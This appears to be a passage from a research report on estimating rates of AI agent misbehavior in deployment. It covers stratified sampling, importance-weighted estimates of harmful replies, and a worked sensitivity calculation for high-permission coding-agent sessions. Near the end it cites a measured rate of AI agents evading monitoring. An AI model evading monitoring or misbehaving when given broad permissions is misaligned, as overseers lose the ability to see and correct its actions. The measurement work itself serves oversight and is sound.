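A uniform sample contains few sessions from rare contexts. If a context makes up 0.1% of sessions and the agent misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 of them, a uniform sample of a million sessions will contain about one failure from that context. Stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, takes more sessions from the risky context. If half of the million came from it, the sample would contain about 500 failures there. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% then gives the context's contribution to the overall failure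 rate. The measured rate is much more precise than under uniform sampling, but any error in the 0.1% figure causes a proportional error in the contribution.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related idea to the model's replies. It samples replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weights each one by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered model. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in a million in the original, it counts as 1/100,000 of a case. This estimates the rate of harmful replies to a given prompt, but usage data is still needed to estimate how common such prompts are.

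A uniform sample gives a rate only for the mix of contexts it contains. To forecast what would happen if bypass mode became twice as common, a developer needs the rate and share for each context.

### A procedure and a worked estimate

The steps below estimate how often misbehavior in the high-autonomy, high-permission context would have occurred per 100,000 Claude Code sessions, including non-interactive ones, in June 2026.

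1. Match the units. Both usage shares are shares of sessions, so the conditional rate must also be per session.
2. Fix the date. Operating software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions between October and April, or by over one point a month, so its June share may have been about 23%. The estimate should not extend past August 14, when Anthropic began making automated review the default. Misbehavior rates also drift. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change between one model and the next.
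3. Correct the classification. The bypass share comes from a recorded setting, but a model assigned the operating software label. If it detected 90% of such sessions and wrongly labeled 5% of the others, the standard correction would lower 21% to about 19%. This and the date adjustment roughly cancel, so the estimate keeps 21%.
4. Add unobserved use as a separate term. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity but gives no number.
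5. Carry ranges through the calculation instead of replacing each one with its midpoint.
6. Vary one input at a time to find which has the largest effect.

Let n be the non-interactive share of sessions, s the share of interactive sessions in the context, h the share of non-interactive sessions in the context, and r the conditional rate. Then

overall rate = r × [(1 − n) × s + n × h]

The middle values for n, h and r are assumptions, and the one for s assumes independence. Together they give 6.7 misbehaviors per 100,000 sessions. Each row of the table changes one input and holds the others at their middle values.

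| Input | Middle value | Range | Misbehaviors per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive sessions in the context (s) | 5.25% | 0% to 21% | 3.0 to 17.7 |
| Non-interactive share of sessions (n) | 30% | 10% to 50% | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Non-interactive sessions in the context (h) | 10% | 0% to 100% | 3.7 to 33.7 |
| Conditional rate (r) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.7 to 66.8 |

The conditional rate has the largest effect on this estimate, so better tests in matching contexts would improve it most. The share of non-interactive sessions in the context has the second-largest effect, and developers could narrow its range by counting those runs and their permission settings. The number of non-interactive sessions has little effect at the middle values, but it would have a large effect if most of them had broad permissions.

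The result ranges from 0 to 605 per 100,000 if every input takes its most extreme value at once, which is unlikely. An analyst could give each input a probability distribution, draw thousands of combinations and report the middle 95% of results. This range would be narrower, but partly because of guesses about the distributions, so the analyst should also publish the full range.

Transluce's direct measurement of 1.9%, or 1,900 per 100,000 sessions, is about three times the maximum estimated here, although its sessions come from a different group of users. If the rate is similar among Claude Code users, either the assumed conditional rates are too low for evasion of monitoring or much of that evasion happens outside this context. In either case, the worked estimate would suit only a rarer kind of misbehavior.
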